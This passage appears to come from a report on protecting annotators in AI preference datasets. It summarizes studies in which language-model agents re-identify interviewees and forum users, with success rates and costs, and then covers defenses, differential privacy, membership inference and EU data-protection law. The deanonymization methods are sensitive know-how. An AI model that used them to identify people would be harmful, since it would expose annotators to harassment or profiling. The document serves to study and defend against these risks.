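Free text is the easiest way for an attacker to identify annotators today. NVIDIA's annotators gave a short reason for each choice, and Community Alignment's annotators explained theirs in 44 percent of annotations. One remark rarely identifies anyone, but a reader can combine all the remarks listed under the same annotator code. Suppose the invented veterinarian from Molise wrote in one task that a suggested dose would kill a horse, and in another that her grandmother spoke Arbëresh, the Albanian of southern Italy. A reader could identify her from those remarks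 with little help from the demographic columns.

Until recently, a person had to read all those remarks and work out who wrote them. Language-model agents, which can search the web and choose what to look up next, now do much of this work. The clearest demonstrations used interviews, which are longer and more personal than most annotators' comments. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts in which professionals, 125 of them scientists, told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some details.

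Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, began with the scientists. A language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an agent then searched the web for the publications. The agent rated its confidence in each candidate and gave reasons for and against the match. Seven interviews produced a match with the top rating, and Li accepted six after checking all seven by hand. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

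Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to seek the participants' consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." Li points out that the interviewer had assured people in the general-workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

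Two other teams have since searched the same transcripts. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had described past research. It named 11 people, and the team judged nine to be correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, covered all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four separate runs. They found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, with a higher rate among scientists than among other workers. No one outside Anthropic has a list of the true names, so all three counts depend on how well the details in the transcripts fit the people named.

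Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews so they could check models' guesses against known answers. They started with real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a language model turn those facts into interviews. They then removed names and other direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of current models to identify the speakers. The best five configurations identified the speaker in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews.

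Several details of this experiment bear on annotators:

- Three models identified 15 to 28 percent of the speakers without any web search, from what they had absorbed in training. Keeping a dataset away from search tools doesn't remove the risk.
- The models' own confidence ratings were a useful filter. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45 percent of all the names they proposed were right, but among the names they rated highly, 89 to 97 percent were. An attacker who doesn't know the truth can therefore discard most of the bad guesses.
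- Automatic masking of names, places and organizations did little. In a sample of interviews that at least one model had solved, some model still identified the speaker in 85 percent after masking.
- Profession mattered a great deal. Averaged across the configurations, models confidently and correctly named about half the professors and only 6 percent of the actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are all online and together point to one person, while a film credit belongs to a large cast.

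The last result suggests that expert annotators are the easiest to identify. If a platform recruits a biologist for her publications, an agent can use her remarks about her work to find those publications, and so find her. An annotator who labels images for a few cents a task and has little public presence is much harder to identify.

Lermen and colleagues also tested whether these methods work on large numbers of people. They collected accounts on the technology forum Hacker News that linked to their owners' LinkedIn pages, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. In a first test, an agent with web access correctly named 226 of 338 people and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

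A second test tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 forum accounts. A language model summarized each account, and a search tool found the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile. One model then chose the most likely match, and a stronger one judged whether it was the same person. With the threshold for accepting a match set so that 99 percent of guesses were right, this method found 45 percent of the owners, while an adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1 percent.

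### Who would want to identify an annotator?

An identifiable record does harm only if someone has a reason to go looking for the person behind it, or comes across her by accident. The people with a reason differ in what they already know:

| Possible attacker | What they already know | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Coworker, relative or former partner | That she annotates, her age, her background | Her politics, faith, sexual orientation or personality scores |
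| Client or platform manager | Her contract and some of her work | Whether she described a confidential project or criticized it |
| Political campaign or data broker | Names and addresses of millions of people | Values and opinions to add to their files |
| Stranger angry about how a chatbot or filter behaves | Only the dataset | Whom to blame and harass for a label |

Xia and colleagues cite press reports that politicians used Mechanical Turk to gather data on workers and their Facebook friends, then matched the profiles to voter records. That data came from tasks posted to collect it, not from a published research dataset.

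In their own 2016 survey of 435 workers, 4.4 percent reported a loss of anonymity and 3.2 percent reported stalking, although many of the latter only suspected it. One worker had used the platform's contact form and found that Amazon had passed his real email address to the requester. Another had heard of a requester who, after a quarrel over rejected work, used a worker's email address to find his Facebook account and leave abusive comments there. These self-reports and secondhand stories concern contact through the platform. They establish that some requesters have motives to pursue workers, but they don't show how often anyone uses published data to do it.

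Li lists several ways identification could hurt the Anthropic interviewees. Some had doubted their own technical skills or criticized their collaborators, and others had described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Annotators' comments can be just as awkward, for instance if someone admits to rushing through tasks or gives a blunt opinion of a religion.

None of these studies documents an annotator who was harmed because someone identified her from a released dataset. This is only weak reassurance, since a person who loses a contract or receives a threatening message may never learn how she was identified. Wrong guesses can also do harm. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model still answered wrongly, it named a specific innocent person 82 percent of the time.

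### How much does an attacker need to know?

Published success rates tend to come from tests that favor the attacker. Wen and Li's artificial interviews all concern people with a public presence, and the researchers caution against treating the results as the risk for a whole population. Lermen and colleagues likewise say that their test accounts were easier than average to identify, because the owners had chosen to reveal who they were. In the LinkedIn test, the attacker also knew that everyone on the list had an account in the pool, but someone with a preference dataset usually doesn't know whether a particular person is in it.

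This last assumption makes a large difference. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 veterinarians against a dataset, and 100 of them really worked on it. The method correctly matches 45 of the 100 and makes no mistakes about the rest of them. It also produces a false match for 1 percent of the 9,900 who never took part, which is 99 people. Only 45 of the 144 matches are right, or 31 percent. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

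Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and π is the share of targets who are in the dataset. TPR is the share of those targets whom the method matches to the right record, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong one. FPIR is the share of targets outside the dataset whom the method matches to any record. In the example, π is 0.01, TPR is 0.45, FMR is 0 and FPIR is 0.01. To reach 90 percent precision, the attacker would have to cut the 99 false matches to 5, and a stricter threshold usually loses some true matches too.

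A cautious attacker can still identify a few people. Lermen and colleagues estimated, using Reddit histories split by date, that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method would find about 9 percent of the true matches with nine in ten guesses correct. That is of little use to someone looking for a particular annotator, but more useful to someone who will settle for any annotator, such as a journalist or a blackmailer.

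Attackers are also more likely to know that a person took part than the counterargument implies. Friends and colleagues often know, and anyone can find out if an annotator lists the platform and project on her LinkedIn page. The calculation about 10,000 veterinarians doesn't apply to attackers who know this, and a rare profile or a couple of remarks may be enough for them to find her in the dataset.

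The risk of identification also grows after a dataset is released. Li notes that some interviewees described papers that had not yet been published, which will become searchable once they are. Models are improving too. On the sample of interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42 percent of the speakers with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95 percent at its highest reasoning setting. A developer who tests a dataset against today's models before releasing it learns little about what models will be able to do with it in two years, when the developer will no longer control the copies.

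## How can annotators be protected in published data and trained models?

A developer can't recall copies of a dataset it has published, so it has to protect annotators before the release. Most defenses remove or blur details, but the details that make someone easy to find are often the ones that show a minority's view. Kibsgaard and colleagues describe the same conflict in brain research, which needs varied participants even though people are safest when their data look alike. Developers need to protect trained models too, because the models can reveal annotators' preferences even if the records are never published.

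### Dropping, blurring and suppressing details

Removing a field that nobody needs doesn't make a dataset less useful. Kibsgaard's team examined a brain-imaging dataset that listed participants' heights, which have little to do with brain scans. Removing height from a table of 464 people cut the number of unique rows from 350 to 159.

However, annotators' other survey answers can reveal a demographic field, such as race, that has been removed from a dataset. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), proposed asking annotators about their online habits as a less invasive substitute for demographics. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), then tried to predict demographics from such answers. Their model guessed race correctly for 47 percent of annotators and gender for 63 percent, substantially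 better than chance, though it did little better than chance on some other traits. For most of the models they tested, the guessed demographics helped predict ratings almost as well as the true ones.

Coarser categories keep a field but make it less precise. In a dataset of 928 people from Amsterdam, at least one of two risk measures flagged 440 participants as unusual, including a 22.8-year-old woman who was attracted mainly to women and identified partly as male. When Kibsgaard's team rounded ages to whole years, the total fell to 102, although the number flagged by both measures rose from 6 to 18. Researchers could keep the data on sexuality by rounding ages instead. This doesn't work when the sensitive detail is also the rare one. Merging the invented veterinarian's Albanian-speaking minority into "Italian" would protect her, but it would also hide any difference between that minority's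 judgments and everyone else's.

Suppression means deleting people with rare profiles or masking some of their values, and it mostly harms minorities. In a study of 70 children, the tools flagged a nine-year-old Black boy from a household with a very low income, partly because only 14 of the children were Black. Deleting everyone like him from a preference dataset would remove the same minority views that a majority vote removes. Masking his family's income would at least preserve his other data. Recruiting more people from small groups improves both privacy and research, but it costs more and has to happen before the work starts.

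### Codes, free text and access

If each annotator gets a new random code for every dataset, researchers can't follow one person's judgments across projects. Removing the codes protects annotators more, but then nobody can tell whether a few annotators consistently disagree with the rest or many make occasional mistakes.

A developer can publish written comments in a separate file without annotator codes or demographics. Readers then can't link one person's comments to each other, but they also can't learn why a particular group disagreed. Masking names in the text is a weak alternative, and it protects people unequally. Mouhammad, Daxenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing on Sensitive Data with Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting*, cite research showing that automatic tools recognize names common among White people better than names common among Black, Hispanic or Muslim people.

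Under controlled access, researchers apply for the data, sign an agreement and sometimes work only on the developer's servers. The developer can keep detailed records of minority annotators intact and can withdraw access later. But it needs staff to review applications, and it decides who may check its work, including whether its critics may. An approved researcher can still recognize a colleague in the data.

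Synthetic annotators are simulated people whose answers replace those of real ones. The simplest version prompts a language model with a profile, such as "Hispanic woman in her forties." This exposes no real annotator but preserves minority views poorly, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics barely help predict a new person's ratings. Simulations can also exaggerate the majority view. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) trained a model to reproduce how people in different countries answer opinion questions. With little or no privacy noise, the model gave its top answer an average probability of 0.75, against a target of 0.58.

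*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes training reward models on real annotators' preferences with a privacy guarantee, then using those models to choose between new answers to public prompts. The resulting data can train a chatbot without exposing the original records, but it can reflect annotators' disagreements only if the reward models have learned them.

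### Differential privacy for one preference

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what someone publishes or learns, so unlike the defenses described so far, it doesn't depend on guesses about what an attacker knows. The simplest method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects.

Suppose an annotator chooses between answers A and B. Software keeps her true choice with probability

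e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise records the opposite. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are safer. At ε = 1 the software keeps 73 percent of choices and flips 27 percent. If the record shows A, she may really have preferred B.

The guarantee is that any record is at most e^ε times as likely under one true preference as under the other. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker's odds can change by no more than the same factor, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. At that setting, an attacker who thought A and B equally likely can become at most 73 percent sure, and one who was already 90 percent sure can reach at most 96 percent.

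The average survives the flipping. If 60 percent of annotators truly prefer A, the expected share of A in the records is

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 ≈ 0.55

Anyone who knows the flipping rate can reverse the calculation (using the unrounded share, 0.546):

true share = (recorded share − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.60

The estimate is noisier than one based on the true answers, and it needs nearly five times as many answers to be as precise. The added noise matters less in a large group, but in a group of 50 it raises the typical error from 7 to 15 percentage points, so a preference of 60 percent could easily look like an even split.

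How well annotators are protected also depends on where the flipping happens. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) analyzes both a local and a central model. In the local model, the developer receives only the randomized answers. This protects annotators even from the developer, but it interferes with quality control, since a careful worker would seem to fail about a quarter of her attention tests. In the central model, the developer holds the true answers and adds noise during training or publication, which doesn't protect annotators if the original records leak.

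Free text is much harder to randomize. Mouhammad and colleagues rewrote requests for flight information with a differentially private method and asked crowdworkers which ones concerned fares. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the workers' labels scored 0.949 when software had only masked personal details and 0.549 after the private rewriting. The rewriting used an ε of 10,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, but it was the smallest value that left the texts somewhat usable.

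### Protecting a label or protecting a person

Most annotators give many answers, and the privacy bounds on those answers add up. If each comparison has an ε of 1, someone who makes 67 comparisons, close to the average of 65 in Community Alignment, has a combined bound of up to 67. An attacker's odds could then change by a factor of e^67, or about 10^29, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

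Suppose an annotator's 67 comparisons each offer a religious and a secular answer, and she always prefers the religious one. After randomization, about 49 of her recorded choices will still be religious. The chance that most of them will be secular is below 1 in 10,000. An attacker can't trust any single recorded choice but can be almost certain of her general preference. This is a worst case, because most comparisons reveal little about any one trait.

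To give the annotator a combined ε of 1, the developer would have to divide it among her answers, leaving about 0.015 for each. The software would then keep 50.4 percent of choices and flip the rest, which is barely better than a coin toss. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the error bound for this approach grows with the number of answers each person gives, even though more data should improve the estimate.

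Their alternative treats each person's answers as a unit. At every training step, it calculates the average change each person's answers would make to the reward model, removes people whose changes differ too much from the rest, and adds noise to the combined result. Removing these people reduces the noise needed, but it could exclude annotators with unusual views, whom a diverse dataset is meant to include. The experiments covered film reviews and summaries of Reddit posts, and did not measure whose preferences the method removed.

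### What a trained model can reveal

A developer that keeps its dataset private may still publish a model trained on it, and deleting an annotator's records later doesn't by itself remove what the model learned from them. The best-studied privacy attack is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker can tell which preference pairs were used to train a chatbot. The attack compares the trained chatbot with an earlier version of the same model and scores each pair by how much more training raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. A pair with a high score was probably in the training data. The paper measures success as the chance that a real training pair scores higher than a pair from outside the training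 data, so 0.5 means guessing.

The result depended heavily on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The attack scored 0.93 against a chatbot trained this way on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, but only 0.52 against one trained through a reward model with a common algorithm called PPO. The PPO chatbot also did slightly better at the task. On an easier task, writing positive film reviews, the attack did little better than guessing against the larger models under either method.

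These figures don't show that reward models are safe to publish. Feng and colleagues attacked the finished chatbots, whereas a reward model is trained directly on the comparisons, as a DPO chatbot is. Their attack also requires access to the earlier model, which is realistic for open models but not for most commercial ones. And the attack reveals that a comparison was in the data, but not who made it.

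Jiang and colleagues ran a test closer to an annotator's concern, in which an attacker who knows both answers uses the model to guess which one the annotator preferred. Some guesses succeed because people tend to agree, so the team compared how much the model improved the attacker's guesses on training pairs and on new pairs. The improvement was 7 to 10 percentage points larger on training pairs with ordinary DPO, and less than 1 point larger with differential privacy at ε = 0.5.

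Personalized models carry a different risk because they are designed to learn what someone is like. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI-powered robots, describes research showing that anyone who can run a robot fine-tuned to one user can infer that user's preferences by watching how it behaves.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, did something similar with AI assistants, using only ordinary requests. In their example, an outsider asks someone's assistant to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant recommends vegetarian places. The outsider repeats the request, then asks the assistant to arrange catering. If the assistant chooses vegetarian food each time, its owner probably prefers it. Across their benchmarks, this method scored more than six times as high as the best earlier attack. Filtering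 the assistant's responses left much of the information recoverable, and stronger controls made the assistant less useful.

These experiments concerned users, but a reward model that takes an annotator's ID code as input is also a personalized model. Anyone who can run it could use it to predict which of two new answers annotator A-20417 would prefer, even on subjects she never judged. Before sharing the model, developers can prevent this by removing the part that represents individual annotators.

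Models can also expose groups. Qi and colleagues trained a model on averaged answers to the World Values Survey and found that an attacker could often tell which region a set of answers came from. Differential privacy for individuals doesn't prevent this, since a region's average hardly depends on any one resident.

### What private training costs

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, limits how far each training example can change the model and adds random noise to every update. It protects the prompt and both answers as well as the preference. Jiang and colleagues found that it added too much noise for DPO. Even with a weak privacy guarantee (ε of 16), their model favored the answer that people preferred in only 55 percent of test pairs, compared with 64 percent without privacy and 50 percent for guessing. Training also took six times as long.

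Their own method, PrivDPO, assumes that the prompts and answers are public and only the preference is secret. Flipping a preference changes the training update in just one direction, so the method adds randomness only there and keeps the average update correct. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary training:

| Training method | What ε covers | ε | Result | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
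| DP-SGD, tested by Jiang and colleagues | One whole record | 16 | 55% of test preferences correct | 64% |
| Randomized response, same team | One preference | 1 | 60.3% correct | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO, same team | One preference | 1 | 63.6% correct | 64.8% |
| Randomized response, tested by Qi and colleagues | One survey label | 1 | 0.748 similarity to national opinion | 0.843 |
| Person-level method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues | All of one person's preferences | 3 | Beat the starting model in 39% of comparisons | – |
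| Same method | All of one person's preferences | 8 | Beat it in 63% | – |

PrivDPO protects one preference at a time with a small loss, and it leaves protection for whole people to future work. The person-level results are much less encouraging. At ε = 3, training made the summaries worse than the starting model's. The result at ε = 8 was better, but that bound allows an attacker's odds to change almost 3,000-fold.

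A privacy label on a model means little without its ε and the unit that ε covers. In Qi and colleagues' main experiment, randomized response performed best at ε = 16, where it matched ordinary training. They calculate that at ε = 9 the method flips fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels on average, so at ε = 16 it almost certainly changed none of them.

Chatbot users also need protection for the text of their conversations. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the prompt, both answers and the preference, but add noise only when training the reward model. That model then ranks answers from an existing chatbot without further privacy loss. Their method outperformed earlier private methods at every ε they tried. Its guarantee covers one record, so the bounds on privacy loss still add up for an annotator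 who contributes many.

### A release decision

The invented US developer, for example, is building a filter for racist insults. It has collected 60 ratings from each of 900 people, along with short written reasons, and the annotators have agreed to publication. Of the annotators, 450 are Black, 310 White, 90 Hispanic, 41 Asian and 9 Native American. The developer also recorded whether each person was familiar with African American English, and only one of the nine Native American annotators was.

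That person is unique in the data. The developer used the language question only to assign tasks, so it can drop that field from the release instead of merging the Asian and Native American annotators into "other." The smallest group then has nine members, and their views remain visible as a group.

| Option | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drop fields | Drop language familiarity and keep race | Only race is needed to compare the groups' ratings |
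| Coarser categories | Not for race | The smallest group already has nine people |
| Suppress rare profiles | No | It would remove Native American views |
| New codes | Yes | Readers need to follow a person within this dataset but not into others |
| Separate demographics from text | Leave the reasons out of the public files | Many describe personal experiences of racism |
| Controlled access | Yes, for the reasons linked to race | Researchers may need them to explain disagreements |
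| Synthetic annotators | No | They can't show what these 900 people thought |
| Differential privacy | Not for this release | Sixty ratings per person would need too much noise |

Someone who knows that a Native American colleague took part still has only nine records to choose from, and knowing how she rated a few comments could be enough to find hers. If the developer considers that too risky, it can publish only each group's average share of comments rated as insults. Differential privacy then becomes practical, because one person can change the Black annotators' average by at most 1/450. With ε = 1 for everything a person contributed, the added noise typically shifts that average by about 0.2 percentage points. It shifts the average for the nine Native American annotators by about 11 points, which makes it almost useless. Adding noise would be pointless if the individual ratings were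 also public.

The developer should decide separately whether to publish the filter. It should first remove any part that predicts individual annotators and test the rest on ratings withheld from training. If the filter reproduces the training ratings much better than the withheld ones, it has probably memorized some of them. In that case, the developer should retrain it before publication or offer it only as an online service that returns a yes or no.

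## What does data-protection law allow to be collected about annotators?

European and Californian law both allow companies to collect an annotator's age, politics or typing speed in some circumstances. What a company may collect depends on why it wants the information, how it gets it, and whether software then uses it to manage the annotator. EU law requires a justification before collection, while California law mostly gives people rights over data that companies already hold.

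### The GDPR, applied to one record

If a platform based in Dublin recruited the invented veterinarian from Molise, annotator A-20417, for a chatbot developer in California, the GDPR would apply to the platform because it is established in the EU. This would be true even if she lived in Nairobi. The GDPR also applies to companies with no European office if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there, for example by logging an Italian annotator's keystrokes.

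An annotator's ratings are personal data, as are her name and age. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments as information about both the examiner and the candidate. An annotator who grades a chatbot's answer and gives her reasons is in much the same position as the examiner.

Most duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. A processor only follows the controller's instructions. The platform is the controller of an annotator's payment records. But if the developer wrote a personality questionnaire and decided what it was for, the developer is a controller of the answers, perhaps jointly with the platform, even if only the platform holds the annotators' names. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility for visitors' data even though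 it received only anonymous statistics.

A controller needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. A platform needs an annotator's bank details to perform its contract with her, and tax law obliges it to keep payment records. For most other data, it will probably rely on "legitimate interests," which requires that the interest be genuine, that no less intrusive method would serve it, and that the annotator's interests don't outweigh it. Timing her tasks to catch people who click at random would probably meet this test, but recording her screen all day for the same purpose is much harder to defend. Consent is another possible basis, though people who need the work may not be free to refuse.

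An annotator's minority status and politics are special-category data, so collecting them requires a second justification from a separate list, which does not include legitimate interests. The developer's realistic options are explicit consent and a research exception, since no employment law requires it to know how its annotators vote. The rules for special-category data can also apply to information that nobody asked for. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that they covered publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a long series of choices between religious and secular answers may be special-category data about the annotator who made them.

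Under the principle of purpose limitation, a platform that scans an annotator's passport to check her identity can't later use the photograph to train a face-recognition model. A new use must be compatible with the original one, given the link between them, the sensitivity of the data and the likely effect on the annotator. Data minimisation lets the platform collect only the data it needs for each purpose, so asking annotators about their sexual orientation for a project on filtering racist insults would breach this principle in Europe.

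The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping data. The platform may have to keep payment records for years but can delete the passport scan soon after the check. It can also destroy the key that links codes to names once disputes about pay and quality are over.

An annotator can ask for a copy of her data, which she should normally receive free and within a month. The Court ruled in 2023 that people who ask are generally entitled to the names of the recipients of their data, not just a description of them. An annotator in the EU whose managers spoke only of "the client," as Katya's did at Mercor, could therefore ask who had received her data. The platform might cite trade secrecy, but it can't use that to withhold everything. A developer that knows annotators only by code may be unable to tell which record is hers, but it has to look if she supplies her code.

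An annotator can also object to any use of her data that the company justifies by legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Such an objection could work against timing logs, but not against payment records, which the company keeps on the basis of the contract and tax law.

The GDPR is more permissive when data is used for research. It presumes that reuse for research is compatible with the original purpose, permits longer storage, and lets a controller refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the study. The controller must adopt safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Research can include privately funded work and technological development, but product improvement doesn't qualify just because a company calls it research. Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta's team published with a paper, has a better claim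 to be research than a private dataset used only to improve a commercial chatbot. The research exception for special-category data also needs a basis in EU or national law, so what is allowed may differ between Italy and Germany.

### When coded data stop being personal

The platform sends the developer coded records and keeps the key. Until the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, it was uncertain whether those records were still personal data when the developer held them.

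The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which never had the key to the codes. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

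The Court held that a personal opinion is information about the person who holds it, without any need to analyze its content or effects. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if it had means of identifying the commenters that it was reasonably likely to use. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The case concerned the data-protection law that binds EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

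The platform must therefore disclose to annotators the recipients of their data, even if the developer can't identify anyone. The developer's own duties depend on what it receives. If it gets only a random code and the judgment "second answer better (2)," has no access to the key, and can't match the rating to anything else, that entry may not be personal data for the developer. The full record of A-20417 almost certainly is personal data, even without the key, because very few women fit its combination of details.

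Whether data counts as personal can change as technology does, because the test considers the cost and effort of identifying someone, and AI agents have sharply reduced both. A file of annotators' written reasons that was anonymous in practice a few years ago may now be personal data for the same recipient. A developer that publishes the file has an even weaker case for calling it anonymous, because the annotator's colleagues can then read it.

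### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one amendment, information would not have counted as personal data for one organization just because another could identify the person. The Commission said this followed the Court's case law. According to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*, the EU's data-protection regulators warned in February 2026 that the new definition would go beyond the case law and significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data are no longer personal.

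The member states sided with the regulators on the definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a compromise text of May 21 deleted three of the Commission's four principal GDPR reforms, including the change to the definition. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its final negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

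Other amendments could still affect annotators. The Council's position would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards, and would clarify the lawful basis for training on personal data. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the teachers' union federation ETUCE, attacked a leaked September draft that expressly recognized legitimate interest as a basis for developing AI. Such a clause would help developers defend reusing annotators' records, although many already claim that basis.

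The Commission also proposed letting organizations refuse some access requests that people make for reasons other than protecting their data. Workers often have such reasons. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Turki also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Omnibus would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. An annotator who wants her timing log to challenge unpaid work is in the same position as these drivers.

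None of this is law yet, and the existing GDPR still applies as of December 2026. The Council can't begin final negotiations until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, which it had not done when White wrote on October 22. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, analyzed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the privacy provisions.

### Extra rules for platforms

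The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, known as the Platform Work Directive, adds stricter data rules for companies that organize paid work through automated systems. Its preamble mentions platforms that split work into small online tasks, such as tagging. The data rules protect independent contractors as well as employees, and they apply to platforms based anywhere if the person works in the EU. So an annotator in Nairobi who works for the Dublin platform has rights under the GDPR but not under the directive. A developer that only buys the work isn't normally a platform, and the rules don't cover projects run by volunteers.

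Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) was still urging governments to act. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that has not passed the necessary law, she has to rely on the GDPR and on judges reading existing law to fit the directive where they can.

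Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect personal data while she is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether she will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
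- infer her ethnicity, migration status, political opinions, beliefs, disability, health, emotional or psychological state, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation;
- establish who she is by comparing her biometric data with a database of other people's.

The last ban still allows a platform to check an annotator's identity by comparing her face with a photograph she supplied earlier, if the GDPR and other laws permit it. The article applies from the start of recruitment, so it would cover an AI interviewer such as Mercor's Melvin when the applicant is seeking platform work in the EU. It also covers any other automated system that makes or supports decisions affecting the worker.

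The ban on inference applies to preference data, so a platform may not use software to estimate an annotator's politics from her ratings and assign her tasks on that basis. A research team that studies the same ratings to understand disagreement is probably outside Article 7 because it isn't managing her, but the GDPR's special-category rules still apply.

Article 8 classifies automated monitoring and decision-making as high-risk processing. The platform must therefore write a data-protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the risks and how the platform will reduce them. It must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the finished assessment.

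Article 9 requires the platform to tell annotators in writing, by their first working day, what it monitors and why, who receives the data, how their behavior influences automated decisions, and on what grounds it may suspend an account or refuse payment. The platform must tell applicants about any system used in recruitment before the process begins. Workers can also take the data generated by their work, including ratings and reviews, to another platform free of charge.

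Platforms may describe recipients by category, for example as "AI developers." An annotator who wants to know which developer will have to make a GDPR access request. Data-protection authorities enforce these articles and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### Does a voluntary personality questionnaire break the rules?

Suppose the invented veterinarian, who scored 4.6 out of 5 for conscientiousness, took the test voluntarily, and the developer stored her score with her ratings to study disagreement. Article 7 would forbid this only if a platform processed data on her "psychological state" through an automated monitoring or decision-making system, or a similar system affecting her.

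Conscientiousness is probably not a "state." Psychologists usually distinguish traits, which stay fairly stable for years, from states such as stress, which can change within an hour. The lawmakers chose the word "state" and put it beside "emotional." But the directive doesn't define the term, and a manager can learn something more lasting from a personality score than from a record of one bad afternoon. A narrow reading that excludes traits fits the wording better, but a court that focused on protecting workers from intrusive profiling could adopt a wider one that includes them.

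How the company uses the score matters more. The directive defines a monitoring system as one that supervises or evaluates people's work or tracks their activities in the work environment, and a decision-making system as one that affects such things as their assignments, pay or access to an account. A spreadsheet that researchers analyze after the project is neither, so the questionnaire is probably lawful under Article 7 if the score stays in that spreadsheet.

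That changes if the platform's software uses the score to send longer tasks to conscientious people. The purpose is then management, and the platform's position depends on a court accepting the distinction between traits and states. Making the questionnaire voluntary doesn't help, because Article 7 has no exception for consent, and the preamble also rejects workers' consent as a basis for platforms to process their data. The ban would plainly apply if the questionnaire asked how stressed annotators felt that day and the software used the answers to assign shifts.

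Researchers can reduce the risk of asking annotators personal questions by asking only after approving the work and pay, and by keeping the answers out of the platform's management software. They still need a lawful basis under the GDPR. Questions about moral values need particular care because answers about purity or authority may reveal someone's religion or politics.

### The ban on emotion recognition at work

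The EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, except by systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the ban's scope, drawing on non-binding guidelines from the European Commission. The ban covers remote work and recruitment. Attention and boredom may count as emotions, but fatigue doesn't because it is a physical state. An employer can't use the medical exception for general monitoring of stress or burnout.

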